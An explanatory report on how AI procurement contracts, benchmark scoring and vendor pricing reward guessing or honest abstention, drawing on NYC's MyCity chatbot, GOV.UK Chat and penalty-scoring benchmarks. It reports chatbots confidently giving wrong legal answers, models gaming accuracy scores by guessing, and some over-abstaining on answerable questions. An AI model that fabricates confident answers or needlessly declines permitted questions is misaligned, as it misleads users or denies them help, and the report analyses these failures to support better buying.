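# How AI procurement contracts can specify and protect abstention

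## What is abstention, and why would a contract need to protect it?

An AI system abstains when it declines to give an answer because it lacks adequate grounds for one. It may output "I don't know", ask for missing information, or pass the case to a named person or team (a hand-off). Any organisation that buys a system to answer questions will sometimes need it to abstain, because some questions have no answer in the material the system works from, and others leave out a fact needed to answer them. How readily a system abstains depends on how its developer trained and configured it, and also on the procurement contract, where the buyer sets out which results to count, which to pay for and which to reject. Buyers who count only answers discourage abstention, usually without meaning to.

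### The MyCity chatbot

In the autumn of 2023, New York City put a chatbot on its MyCity website to answer business owners' questions about city rules. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised information from more than 2,000 official web pages. The following March, the news outlets The Markup and THE CITY published the results of their tests of the chatbot. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), it answered that businesses could take their workers' tips and refuse cash, both of which are illegal. It also answered that landlords could discriminate against tenants who pay with housing vouchers, which the law allows only in rare circumstances.

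In each case, the system told the owner that something illegal was allowed. A correct answer would have been best, but a system that could not produce one reliably could have sent the owner to the responsible city office, and the owner would only have had to make a phone call.

The Associated Press' *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024) reported that Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online while conceding that its answers were "wrong in some areas". City staff added a more prominent notice to the page warning visitors not to use the responses as legal or professional advice, which shifted responsibility to the reader without changing the answers. When The Markup then asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, the output was: "Yes, you can use this bot for professional business advice."

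City staff later improved some of the answers and also appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would take, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). By 2025 the chatbot was also failing to answer questions squarely within its remit. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes how auditors asked how far from the property line a restaurant could leave its trash. The chatbot returned an apology that it had no information. When they asked again in the same words, they got a detailed answer. The chatbot answered a question about summer camps for a five-year-old in one word order but not in another. The Office of Technology and Innovation, which ran the chatbot, reviewed 48 questions that it should have answered and found that 23 had gone unanswered, including one about who the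 mayor was. Those 48 questions are too few to give a rate for the whole service.

Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026, put its cost at around half a million dollars and listed it among possible budget savings. The city had taken it down by 4 February. In October 2026 Mamdani's administration proposed a rule for private companies. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that businesses would have to disclose their automated customer service, offer customers a person instead, and avoid irrelevant or incorrect replies. *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York* (Gold, 2026) reports that businesses would have to hand customers over quickly once a chatbot cannot fulfil a request. The rule is still a proposal, and it does not address the city's own purchases.

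### What counts as an abstention

Researchers define abstention more broadly than a contract should. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention in language models, defines it as any refusal to answer, and includes both refusals because of potential harm and expressions of uncertainty. If a vendor can count blocked requests, vague answers and server crashes as abstentions, the buyer cannot tell whether the system can recognize when it is unlikely to answer correctly.

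The UK government's chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, is an example of abstention in the narrower sense. It answers questions about public services using guidance from the government's website. In public pilots, its developers found that people sometimes phrased questions in a way the system could not answer with confidence, and some of them got no answer. The team then added clarifying questions for ambiguous requests, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Asking for the missing detail is a form of abstention, and often the most useful one, because the user can supply the detail immediately. The team follows the principle, stated in the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), that a partial response that admits its limits, or no answer, is better than misleading information.

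**Policy refusal** means declining a request because the vendor's rules forbid it, whatever the system knows, so better source material would not prevent it. GOV.UK Chat has such rules too, although the government team sets them. According to *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), software scans each question for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers, and rejects the question if it finds one. Someone who asks how to apply for free childcare and includes an email address gets a rejection, even if the answer is on the first page the system would have retrieved. A further check, described in the developers' documentation *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, screens finished answers for material such as political rhetoric or advice on anything illegal.

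Policy refusals are already disputed in US federal contracts, so a buyer has a practical reason to keep them separate from abstentions. The separation also has some technical support. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) used matched prompts to compare the two inside language models, found a shared component but distinct features in the final layers, and concluded that refusal is not a single behaviour.

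The two can be hard to tell apart from the output alone. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a taxonomy of refusals, classifies a refusal as policy-based when the stated reason is a guideline or a provider's rule. But the stated reason may be wrong. The MyCity chatbot's apology about restaurant trash ended with a statement that its knowledge was limited to New York City government topics. That reads like a rule about scope, but trash disposal was within scope, and the same question later got a full answer. An assessor therefore has to look at the question and the system's records as well as the wording.

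**Hedged wording** attached to an answer also differs from abstention. In May 2026 the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British body that publishes tax guidance, tested GOV.UK Chat on tax questions. One tester wrote that their pension was £33,000 and asked whether they had to give back their heating payment. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that the answer began, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." Repayment depends on whether total taxable income exceeds £35,000, so other income could have reversed the answer. The chatbot went on to suggest checking the threshold, but a reader who stopped at the first line would have missed that. For scoring purposes, the response counts as an answer despite the caveat. If the chatbot had abstained, it would have asked about other income first.

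How a scorer classifies hedges can decide which of two systems looks more careful. Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *MARO*, compared systems that answer questions from 245 Korean policy reports, and coded each response as a clean refusal, a hedge or an answer. Their own system, which uses five language-model agents, tended to hedge on unanswerable questions. A simpler system that retrieves passages and answers from them refused those questions cleanly, but it also refused about a fifth of the answerable ones. With only two categories, a scorer would have to count each of the first system's hedges as either caution or an answer, and that choice would change the system's record on unanswerable questions. Only 10 of the 100 test questions were unanswerable, so the study illustrates the coding problem but gives only a rough measure of how common each behaviour is.

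A **technical failure** also leaves the user without an answer, but it doesn't result from a judgement about the question. For example, the server may return an error, the request may run too long, or traffic may hit a usage limit. *GOV.UK Chat Alerts*, a now dated documentation page from the GOV.UK Chat developers, lists separate alerts for such conditions. A contract also needs to separate technical failures from abstentions. Otherwise, the vendor could hide downtime by logging outages as abstentions, or the buyer could penalise the vendor for caution by logging abstentions as failed requests.

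### Where a purchase rewards or punishes abstention

A purchase normally runs through five stages, and each can push a vendor towards guessing or away from it.

| Stage | What happens | What punishes abstention | What rewards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solicitation | The buyer publishes its requirements and invites bids | A requirement that the system answer every question | A requirement to decline when the source material holds no answer |
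| Evaluation of bids | The buyer scores the competing offers, often on a trial set of questions | Ranking bidders by right answers alone | Deducting points for wrong answers |
| Acceptance test | The delivered system must pass before the buyer is obliged to accept and pay for it | A test in which every question has an answer | Unanswerable questions, on which abstaining is the correct response |
| Service levels | A service-level agreement sets measurable performance in live use and the consequence of missing it | A target for the share of questions closed without staff | Limits on errors among answers, and a standard for hand-offs |
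| Renewal | The buyer decides whether to extend the contract, and on what terms | Usage figures that treat each hand-off as a failure | A review of what became of the declined cases |

A buyer's freedom to write its own terms depends on the product. *Contract clauses*, the Open Contracting Partnership's guidance for public bodies that buy AI, says that buyers can write their requirements into the contract for a customised system. For an off-the-shelf product, they compare the vendor's standard licence terms with their requirements and look for gaps. So a buyer of a standard chatbot may have influence mainly through its choice between bidders. The guidance also warns that unrealistic demands on matters such as accuracy can prolong negotiations or make them fail. This may favour abstention clauses, since a vendor can more plausibly agree that its system will decline some questions than that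 it will answer every one correctly.

MyCity shows how lopsided the tests can be. Before deployment, the Office of Technology and Innovation required pages to respond in under three seconds on average and under five seconds at the 90th percentile. The New York City Comptroller reports no comparable pass mark for wrong answers or for declining to answer. The auditors recommended structured testing to find inaccurate or inconsistent responses. The Office replied that it already did such testing and supplied a one-page summary of a 2023 test, but the summary had too little detail for the auditors to tell whether the test had covered inaccurate or inconsistent responses.

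Even a team that values abstention can end up with a target that discourages it. The Government Digital Service reports that GOV.UK Chat now answers 88% of the questions within its scope, and plans to raise that figure. This may well be the right goal if the guidance answers the remaining 12%. But if the guidance covers some of them poorly or not at all, the system could answer those only by guessing. The answer rate doesn't distinguish between these cases, so a buyer who copied it into a service-level agreement would need a second measure.

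### Four measures and two vendors

In a hypothetical example, a city wants an assistant that advises residents on benefits using only the rules the city supplies. It tests two products on the same 1,000 questions. Of these, 800 can be answered from the rules. The other 200 cannot be answered as asked, for instance because entitlement depends on savings and the resident has not said how much they have. Any answer to one of these 200 counts as wrong.

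Vendor A's system answers every question and gets 680 right and 320 wrong. Its errors include all 200 unanswerable questions and 120 answerable ones. Vendor B's system gets 640 right and 80 wrong, and abstains on 280, of which 180 are unanswerable and 100 are answerable.

An abstention on a question that the system could not answer reliably from the information it had is a warranted abstention. One on a question that it should have been able to answer is an over-abstention. The comparison then needs four measures:

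| Measure | How to calculate it | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Answers given ÷ all questions | 1,000/1,000 = 100% | 720/1,000 = 72% |
| Error rate among answers | Wrong answers ÷ answers given | 320/1,000 = 32% | 80/720 = 11.1% |
| Warranted abstention rate | Abstentions on unanswerable questions ÷ unanswerable questions | 0/200 = 0% | 180/200 = 90% |
| Over-abstention rate | Abstentions on answerable questions ÷ answerable questions | 0/800 = 0% | 100/800 = 12.5% |

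*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) defines the last two in the same way, as the rates at which a model abstains on questions that call for abstention and on answerable questions.

A city that compares only the number of right answers will choose Vendor A, 680 to 640. That measure favors guessing, because a guess can earn a point and an abstention cannot. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) identifies this bias in AI testing generally. Vendor A gives 40 more right answers than Vendor B, but also 240 more wrong ones. Vendor B leaves 280 residents for staff to help, including 100 the system should have been able to help. Which product is better depends on how much a wrong answer harms the resident and how much a hand-off costs the city.

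No single measure is enough to choose a vendor. A system that declined every question would score 100% for warranted abstention, and Vendor A has a perfect over-abstention rate only because it never abstains. A buyer also can't infer the abstention figures from a good accuracy score. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a set of tests built around unanswerable questions, found that better accuracy did not necessarily bring better abstention. The models it tested, including GPT-4o and o1, are now old, so the finding may not apply to current products, but it is a reason to measure abstention separately.

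*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that dividing questions into answerable and unanswerable, as the 800/200 split does, leaves no place for questions that have an answer but are too hard for the particular model, such as very hard mathematics problems. Some of Vendor B's 100 over-abstentions might be on questions of this kind, where the rules give an answer but only through a chain of exceptions that the system cannot follow reliably. In those cases, declining was the safest thing the system could do, but the city still did not get the help it was paying for. The example counts all 100 against the vendor, on the view that a product sold to apply the rules should be able to apply them.

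Buyer and vendor also have to agree on the denominator for each rate. New York's Office of Technology and Innovation told the auditors that the MyCity chatbot was more than 95% accurate. The Office had divided by the number of prompts recorded, while the New York City Comptroller divided by the number of questions asked and got between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. The Office also put negative feedback at about 2.25% of all responses, which counts every user who left no rating as satisfied. Of the 70 users who left a rating in July and August, 50 gave a thumbs down.

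## Why does buying on accuracy reward guessing?

Buyers who compare systems by accuracy usually measure the share of all questions that each system answers correctly. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn nothing. If a system has a probability p of getting a question right, its expected score is p if it answers and 0 if it abstains. Answering therefore never lowers the expected score, and any chance of being right raises it. A vendor that wants the highest score should set its system to answer every question, including those that the source material does not cover.

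If the city in the benefits assistant example requires 65% accuracy, it accepts Vendor A at 68% and rejects Vendor B at 64%.

Vendor B can easily fix this by switching off abstention and letting its system guess. The 180 unanswerable questions it had declined will all produce wrong answers. But if the system correctly answers just 10 of the 100 answerable ones it had also declined, its total rises from 640 to 650, which is enough to pass. The city would then accept a product it had previously rejected, even though the number of wrong answers had risen from 80 to 350.

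More capable models make fewer errors, but buying on accuracy still rewards them for guessing. The best possible system for this city would answer the 800 answerable questions correctly and abstain on the other 200. A system that got the same 800 right and made up answers to the other 200 would have the same accuracy, 80%. OpenAI points out that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real-world questions are unanswerable no matter how large the model is or how well it searches.

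### Adding an error penalty

A buyer can change the incentive by deducting points for wrong answers, as some exams do. Suppose a wrong answer loses L points, while a right answer still earns 1 and an abstention 0. Vendor A, with 320 wrong answers, then scores 680 − 320L, and Vendor B, with 80, scores 640 − 80L. B scores higher if L is more than 1/6. The city should therefore prefer B if it thinks a wrong answer does more than a sixth as much harm as a right answer does good.

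The penalty also determines when a system should answer. With a chance p of being right, the expected score from answering is p − L(1 − p). This is better than the 0 for abstaining when p(1 + L) is greater than L, so the system should answer only when

p > L/(1 + L).

| Error penalty L | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Vendor A's score | Vendor B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 680 | 640 |
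| 1 | 50% | 360 | 560 |
| 3 | 75% | −280 | 400 |
| 9 | 90% | −2,200 | −80 |

The break-even penalty of 1/6 fits the same rule because it corresponds to a threshold of one in seven. Vendor A gave 280 more answers than Vendor B and got 40 more right, which is also one in seven.

At L = 9, even Vendor B scores below zero, because 11.1% of its answers were wrong and any error rate above 10% gives a negative score at that penalty. A system that declined every question would score 0 and win. So a buyer shouldn't pick a high penalty just to look strict. If a typical error means the resident has to make a phone call, L = 9 will push vendors to abstain too often. But 9 may be too low if a typical error deprives someone of several months of benefits.

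Staff may have to deal with abstentions, so the buyer can also deduct h points for each hand-off. The system should then answer whenever p exceeds (L − h)/(1 + L). With L = 3 and h = 0.5, the threshold falls from 75% to 62.5%. With h = 0.5, the two vendors score equally at L = 0.75 instead of L = 1/6, because Vendor B now loses points for its 280 hand-offs.

### Evidence from AI benchmarks

Developers face the same incentive when they test their models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026) that accuracy scoring helps explain why language models produce confident falsehoods, or hallucinations. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, which sells models that compete on these benchmarks and so has an interest in an explanation that partly blames them. But anyone can check the scoring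 argument, and the code for the experiment is public.

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, and Kalai and colleagues prove that this leads to errors even when the text contains none. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage. Later training can teach it to abstain instead, but developers often judge that training by accuracy, which counts an abstention the same as a wrong answer.

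To see how common such scoring is, the researchers examined ten benchmarks from four well-known leaderboards in mid-2025. Only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little. WildBench uses language models to grade replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so "I don't know" can score lower than a made-up answer. SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix software problems, gives a wrong fix and an admission of uncertainty the same mark. These ten benchmarks don't cover the whole field. One of the leaderboards belongs to a collection of hundreds of tests, some of which do accept "I don't know".

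The article then compares two OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. *Measuring short-form factuality* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Its ideal model would not attempt a question when it was not confident of the answer. But people often quote only the accuracy figure. The last column below shows this report's measure, the error rate among answers, calculated from the published results.

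| What the researchers told the model | Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 78.9% |
| Only the question | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 56.5% |
| Wrong answers carry no penalty | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 79.7% |
| Wrong answers carry no penalty | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 77.9% |

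When given only the questions, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. A penalty above about 0.08 per wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead. When the researchers told both models that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything and overtook o4-mini in accuracy, which shows that it had scored lower because it abstained, not because it was less able to answer correctly.

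### The open-rubric experiment

An open rubric is a test that tells the system how right answers, wrong answers and abstentions will be scored. Kalai and colleagues wanted to know whether stating the rubric would make developers more likely to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. The method was a consistency check in which the model answers a question twice and then judges whether the answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and abstains otherwise.

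In February 2026, they ran all 4,326 SimpleQA questions on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. (The code's documentation, *Reproducing the experiments*, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.) All four models now have successors. The table gives the average score per question, where 1 means every answer was right.

| Model | Consistency check | Rubric not stated, L = 0 | Rubric not stated, L = 1 | Rubric stated, L = 0 | Rubric stated, L = 1 |
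|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | No | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | No | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

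With no stated rubric and no penalty, the score is ordinary accuracy, and the check lowered it for all four models. Grok 4's score fell from 0.49 to 0.36. But the check also cut Grok 4's wrong answers from 47% of questions to 15%, as the difference between its scores at L = 0 and L = 1 shows. A developer or buyer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the version without the check.

Once the researchers stated the rubric, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. The improvement at L = 0 is weak evidence about abstention, however, because abstaining is pointless without a penalty, so the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead. The results at L = 1 are more useful to a buyer. Stating the rubric raised every model's score even without the check, and Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. The models could adjust how readily they abstained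 when they knew the penalty for an error.

The models didn't adjust enough at higher penalties. At L = 3 and L = 9, all four scored below zero without the check, even with the rubric stated, so a system that always abstained would have beaten them with a score of 0. The rubric made answering worthwhile only with a better than 75% chance of being right at L = 3, or 90% at L = 9. The negative scores mean that more than a quarter of the answers given were wrong at L = 3, and more than a tenth at L = 9. The models were overconfident and kept answering when their real chances were below those thresholds.

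The scores without a stated rubric show how large the effect can be. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the four, got 71% of questions right and 28% wrong. Its score is therefore 0.71 − 3 × 0.28, or about −0.13, at L = 3, and about −1.81 at L = 9.

The experiment is a limited guide to products. The researchers used default settings and did not intend a controlled comparison between the models. SimpleQA consists of short trivia questions, whereas a benefits assistant works from documents supplied by the buyer. The article also acknowledges that real users rarely state how confident they want a system to be. A buyer can address this by agreeing a penalty with the vendor, who can put it in the system's standing instructions.

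Kalai and colleagues also show that a buyer can get the same ranking without negative marks. The buyer gives 0 for a wrong answer, instead of deducting L, and L/(1 + L) for an abstention. With L = 3, an abstention earns 0.75, so Vendor A scores 680 and Vendor B scores 640 + 210 = 850. This may be easier to fit into a bid evaluation that awards points from zero upwards. However, a system that declines every question would score 750, so the buyer also needs to set a minimum for coverage.

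### A leaderboard that penalises wrong answers

Some public rankings now deduct points for errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced one for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so L is 1.

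The ranking also reports a hallucination rate, which differs from the error rate among answers. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and abstentions. Vendor A's rate would be 320/320, or 100%, and Vendor B's would be 80/360, or 22%.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version launched in October 2026, lists these leaders:

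| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 at a lower setting, 67% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% |
| Lowest hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

No model appears among the top three for both accuracy and hallucination rate. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right and had a net score of 46, which implies that it got about 22% wrong and gave partial answers or abstained on the remaining 10%. When it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 70% of the time. The published figures also imply that Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. These two models resemble Vendors A and B. A buyer who ranks them by accuracy will choose Fable 5.1, but deducting more than about half a point for each error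 puts Carbon ahead.

Carbon would also score above zero at L = 9 on these figures, since about 7% of its answers were wrong. None of the four models in the *Nature* article did as well without the consistency check, but the questions differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A model can abstain more often without becoming less accurate. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. But a low hallucination rate is not enough by itself, because a system that declined every question would get 0%. In an earlier copy of the ranking, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters.

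Many buyers will look only at an overall ranking, not at the results of individual tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains how AA-Omniscience feeds into the company's general index, where accuracy has a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate 5%. Guessing can lower the index score even though accuracy has twice the weight, because the hallucination rate has a smaller denominator, which counts only wrong answers and abstentions. A system with 600 right answers, 40 wrong ones and 360 abstentions earns 6 index points for accuracy and 4.5 for avoiding hallucinations. If it then answers 100 of the questions it had abstained on and gets half of them right, it earns 6.5 and about 3.7, so its total falls from 10.5 to 10.2.

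Most of the other eight tests in the index award marks only for correct or completed work, so a buyer who chooses by the overall index still relies mainly on scores that give no credit for abstaining.

### From benchmarks to purchases

The *Nature* article is about developers, who choose training data and methods partly by benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues also state that evaluations inform which models get deployed, but they didn't test this or study purchases. How much of their argument applies to buyers depends on whether the buyer is choosing between finished products or trying to change one.

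A buyer who chooses between finished products by counting only right answers scores them the same way an accuracy benchmark does. The city with the 65% threshold therefore gets the system that guesses more, even if neither vendor changes its product in response to the incentive.

A buyer's criteria may also lead vendors to change their systems, but this is less certain. The change would be easy to make. GPT-5-mini's abstention rate fell from 63.2% of questions to 1.5% after a change in its instructions, with no retraining. A bidder could make a similar change before a trial and reverse it afterwards, which is one reason for a buyer to build its own test. A vendor paid per answer would have a further reason to let its system keep guessing.

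Some evidence suggests that developers care about public rankings. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reports that Meta's chief AI officer mocked Google online after Meta's new model passed all of Google's on the Artificial Analysis index. Scores on AA-Omniscience have also risen. When the test was new, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that leading models scored only slightly above 0. The best score is now 54, on a version from which the company has removed questions that had become too easy. But models improved in most respects over the same year, so it is hard to say how much of the rise, if any, came from the penalty.

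Even if developers respond to rankings, they may not respond to a single customer, because a leaderboard reaches all of a developer's potential customers while a city's tender concerns one contract. A large buyer commissioning a customised system can reasonably expect a vendor to adjust how readily the system abstains, but a small buyer of a standard product probably can't. A direct test would compare how the same vendor configures its system for bids scored with and without an error penalty. Neither the *Nature* experiment nor the Artificial Analysis rankings make that comparison, so they are stronger evidence for using an error penalty to choose a vendor than for expecting the penalty to change a vendor's product.

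## Which prices and service levels penalise an honest "I don't know"?

Once a system is in use, the vendor is paid under the price terms and the buyer judges the system by its service levels. Either can undo a careful choice of vendor. If the city in the benefits example pays $1 per answer, Vendor A earns $1,000 for every 1,000 questions and Vendor B earns $720. Vendor B loses $280 by abstaining, including $180 on questions where any answer would have been wrong.

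Some vendors of customer-service AI charge for each case the system resolves. Whether this protects the buyer from bad answers depends on what the vendor counts as resolved and whether it charges for a hand-off.

### Paying for resolved cases

Fin, the AI agent from the company formerly called Intercom, costs $0.99 per resolution. Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes* that Fin records a resolution when it has given an answer and the customer either confirms that it helped or leaves without asking for more help. The buyer therefore pays even when a customer gives up in frustration, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to staff.

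Fin charges nothing when it tells the customer that it has no answer and an employee steps in, when it makes an ordinary hand-off, or when the customer doesn't reply to its clarifying question. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Fin cancels the charge. Similar rules apply when Fin's agent runs on another company's helpdesk software, where 24 hours of silence after an answer counts as a resolution. When a customer asks for a person, the charge depends on the helpdesk. Fin doesn't charge for those conversations on other companies' helpdesks. On Intercom's own, the buyer can have Fin collect more details first, and if the customer gives up then, Fin charges for a resolution.

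The buyer pays nothing for an abstention, so on a question that Fin can't answer reliably, the vendor earns $0 if Fin abstains and $0.99 if it guesses and the customer leaves the conversation. Customers will challenge some wrong answers, but probably not the ones that sound right. For example, a New York landlord who wrongly read on MyCity that he could turn away tenants with housing vouchers had no reason to go back and complain.

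Fin does charge for one type of hand-off. A buyer can write a Procedure, a set of instructions for handling one kind of case, that ends with a transfer to staff. Since 12 March 2026, when Fin (2026) switched from charging for resolutions to charging for "outcomes", a completed transfer of this kind has cost the same $0.99. Intercom's stated reason was that a full resolution isn't always the outcome the buyer wants. The vendor therefore earns as much from handing over as from answering in cases the buyer foresees, but it still earns nothing when Fin hands over a case only because it has no answer.

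Zendesk is stricter about customers who leave. Under the terms it introduced on 18 May 2026, a language model assesses the conversation after 72 hours without a follow-up. Zendesk charges only if the model classifies the request as satisfactorily resolved. Otherwise, the case becomes a "contained resolution", which is free. Cases that end with staff are also free. Zendesk therefore earns nothing from answers that plainly failed. But because the model assesses the text of the conversation, it may well pass a confident wrong answer that the customer accepted. Zendesk also runs the check that determines what it charges.

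A buyer can lose even this protection by copying the wrong figure into a service-level agreement. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) explains that the automated resolution rate on its dashboard used to count only verified resolutions, and now counts contained ones as well. Suppose 1,000 conversations include 500 verified resolutions, 200 contained ones and 300 that went to staff or consisted of small talk. The old rate would be 50% and the new one 70%. A system that had missed a 65% target would now meet it without any change in its answers.

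For Salesforce's AI agents, *Agentforce Pricing* lists $2 per conversation, $2 per resolution for the Help Agent, and flat-fee access at $125 per user per month. Buyers can also pay per action, which Salesforce (2025) priced at $0.10. A vendor paid per conversation should earn the same whether the system answers or abstains. If it is paid per action, it earns more from whichever response takes more steps, and answering a question from the buyer's documents counts as an action.

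The effect of the $2 resolution price depends on what counts as a resolution. When Salesforce introduced that price, it left open how it decides that a case is resolved, as Martin reported in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*. Salesforce's buyer's guide, *AI Customer Service Automation in Australia*, defines the resolution rate as the share of inquiries that AI handles from start to finish without human intervention. By that definition, every hand-off lowers the rate, while a wrong answer lowers it only if a person later has to step in.

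### Service levels in live use

A buyer that wants to save money on staff may set a target for the share of contacts that never reach staff, known as **deflection** or **containment**. If every abstention leads to a hand-off, Vendor A scores 100% and Vendor B 72%. Vendor B could raise its score by guessing, or by telling residents "I don't know" without giving them anyone to contact, because residents who give up don't reach staff.

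If a contract sets a target for **completion rate** and counts only answers as complete, a case counts against the vendor whenever the system hands it over or the user ignores a clarifying question. A buyer can avoid this by naming a hand-off as a valid end point, as Fin's customers do when they write a Procedure.

**Response time** targets can penalise abstention because a system may need time to find out that it doesn't know. A quick "I don't know" would improve the average, but a tight limit, such as MyCity's average of three seconds, could discourage a vendor from adding the consistency check from the *Nature* experiment, which needs two answers to every question. Clarifying questions lengthen the conversation, so they hurt the vendor if the target is for total time to a solution rather than time to the first reply.

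**User satisfaction** ratings probably favour guessing too. Users tend to rate a response soon after reading it, when an abstention has already disappointed them but they often can't tell whether an answer is right. They may discover a convincing error only later, or never. A buyer could test for this by having staff grade a sample of rated answers for accuracy and compare the grades with the ratings.

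A model's performance after deployment can also affect whether a vendor keeps using it. Zendesk tracks resolution rate, edit rate and latency once a model is live, according to OpenAI, one of its suppliers. A model that hands over more cases will have a lower resolution rate, even if it was right to hand them over.

To standardise service levels for AI agents, *AgentSLA* (Jouneaux and Cabot, 2025) proposes a language in which a buyer and a vendor can write an agreement that software can read and check. Each objective compares a measure with a threshold, and the parties can join several objectives with "and" or "or". They can average a measure over a period, track how it drifts, and record how uncertain it is. The example agreement requires the agent to begin its reply in less than one second, on average, over the last ten messages.

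The language's built-in measures cover accuracy, speed, bias, energy use and water consumption, but not abstention, coverage or hand-offs. The closest measure is the level of human oversight, which belongs to a category called autonomy. Jouneaux and Cabot treat how often an agent needs to ask the user for new information as a sign of how autonomous it is. So the language could record a useful clarifying question only as reduced autonomy. Users can't yet add their own measures, although the researchers plan to allow it.

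A buyer could still protect abstention indirectly by combining two of the existing measures, precision and recall. For a question-answering system, precision can mean right answers divided by answers given, and recall can mean right answers divided by answerable questions. By these definitions, Vendor A has 68% precision and 85% recall, and Vendor B has 88.9% and 80%. If the contract required at least 85% precision and 75% recall, B would qualify and A would not. A system that declined every question would also fail, because its recall would be zero.

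### The economics of paying for what is easy to count

In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled what happens when a buyer can measure only part of what it wants. In their model, an agent divides effort between several tasks, some easier to measure than others. If the buyer pays more for the measurable task, the agent shifts effort towards it and neglects the rest. Teachers paid by test scores, for instance, may spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking. When the neglected task matters enough, the best contract may be a fixed wage, provided the agent will do reasonable work without a bonus.

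A price per resolution fits this model well. The vendor can easily count closed conversations, but someone has to read a case to judge whether the answer was right or the abstention warranted. But a fixed fee is riskier with an AI vendor than with a teacher, because the vendor can save money on every question by using a cheaper AI model, and the buyer may not notice.

In *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024) look for prices that prevent this. In their model, the vendor privately chooses between language models to maximise its profit, an automated evaluator scores each response, and the buyer pays according to the score. Both sides know how often each model earns each score. Only the vendor knows what each model costs to run, but the buyer knows an upper limit on the difference in cost. The buyer wants the cheapest contract that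 makes the best model the most profitable choice for the vendor.

When a buyer pays only for tasks that meet a simple pass-or-fail test, the seller's extra income from using the better model has to cover its extra cost. If the better model costs 10 cents more per task and passes 80% of the time instead of 60%, the buyer must pay at least 50 cents per pass, because 20% of 50 cents is 10 cents. The closer the two pass rates, the higher the payment must be. The researchers found that contracts cost more for an easy set of programming problems than for a harder set, because the models differed more on the harder set.

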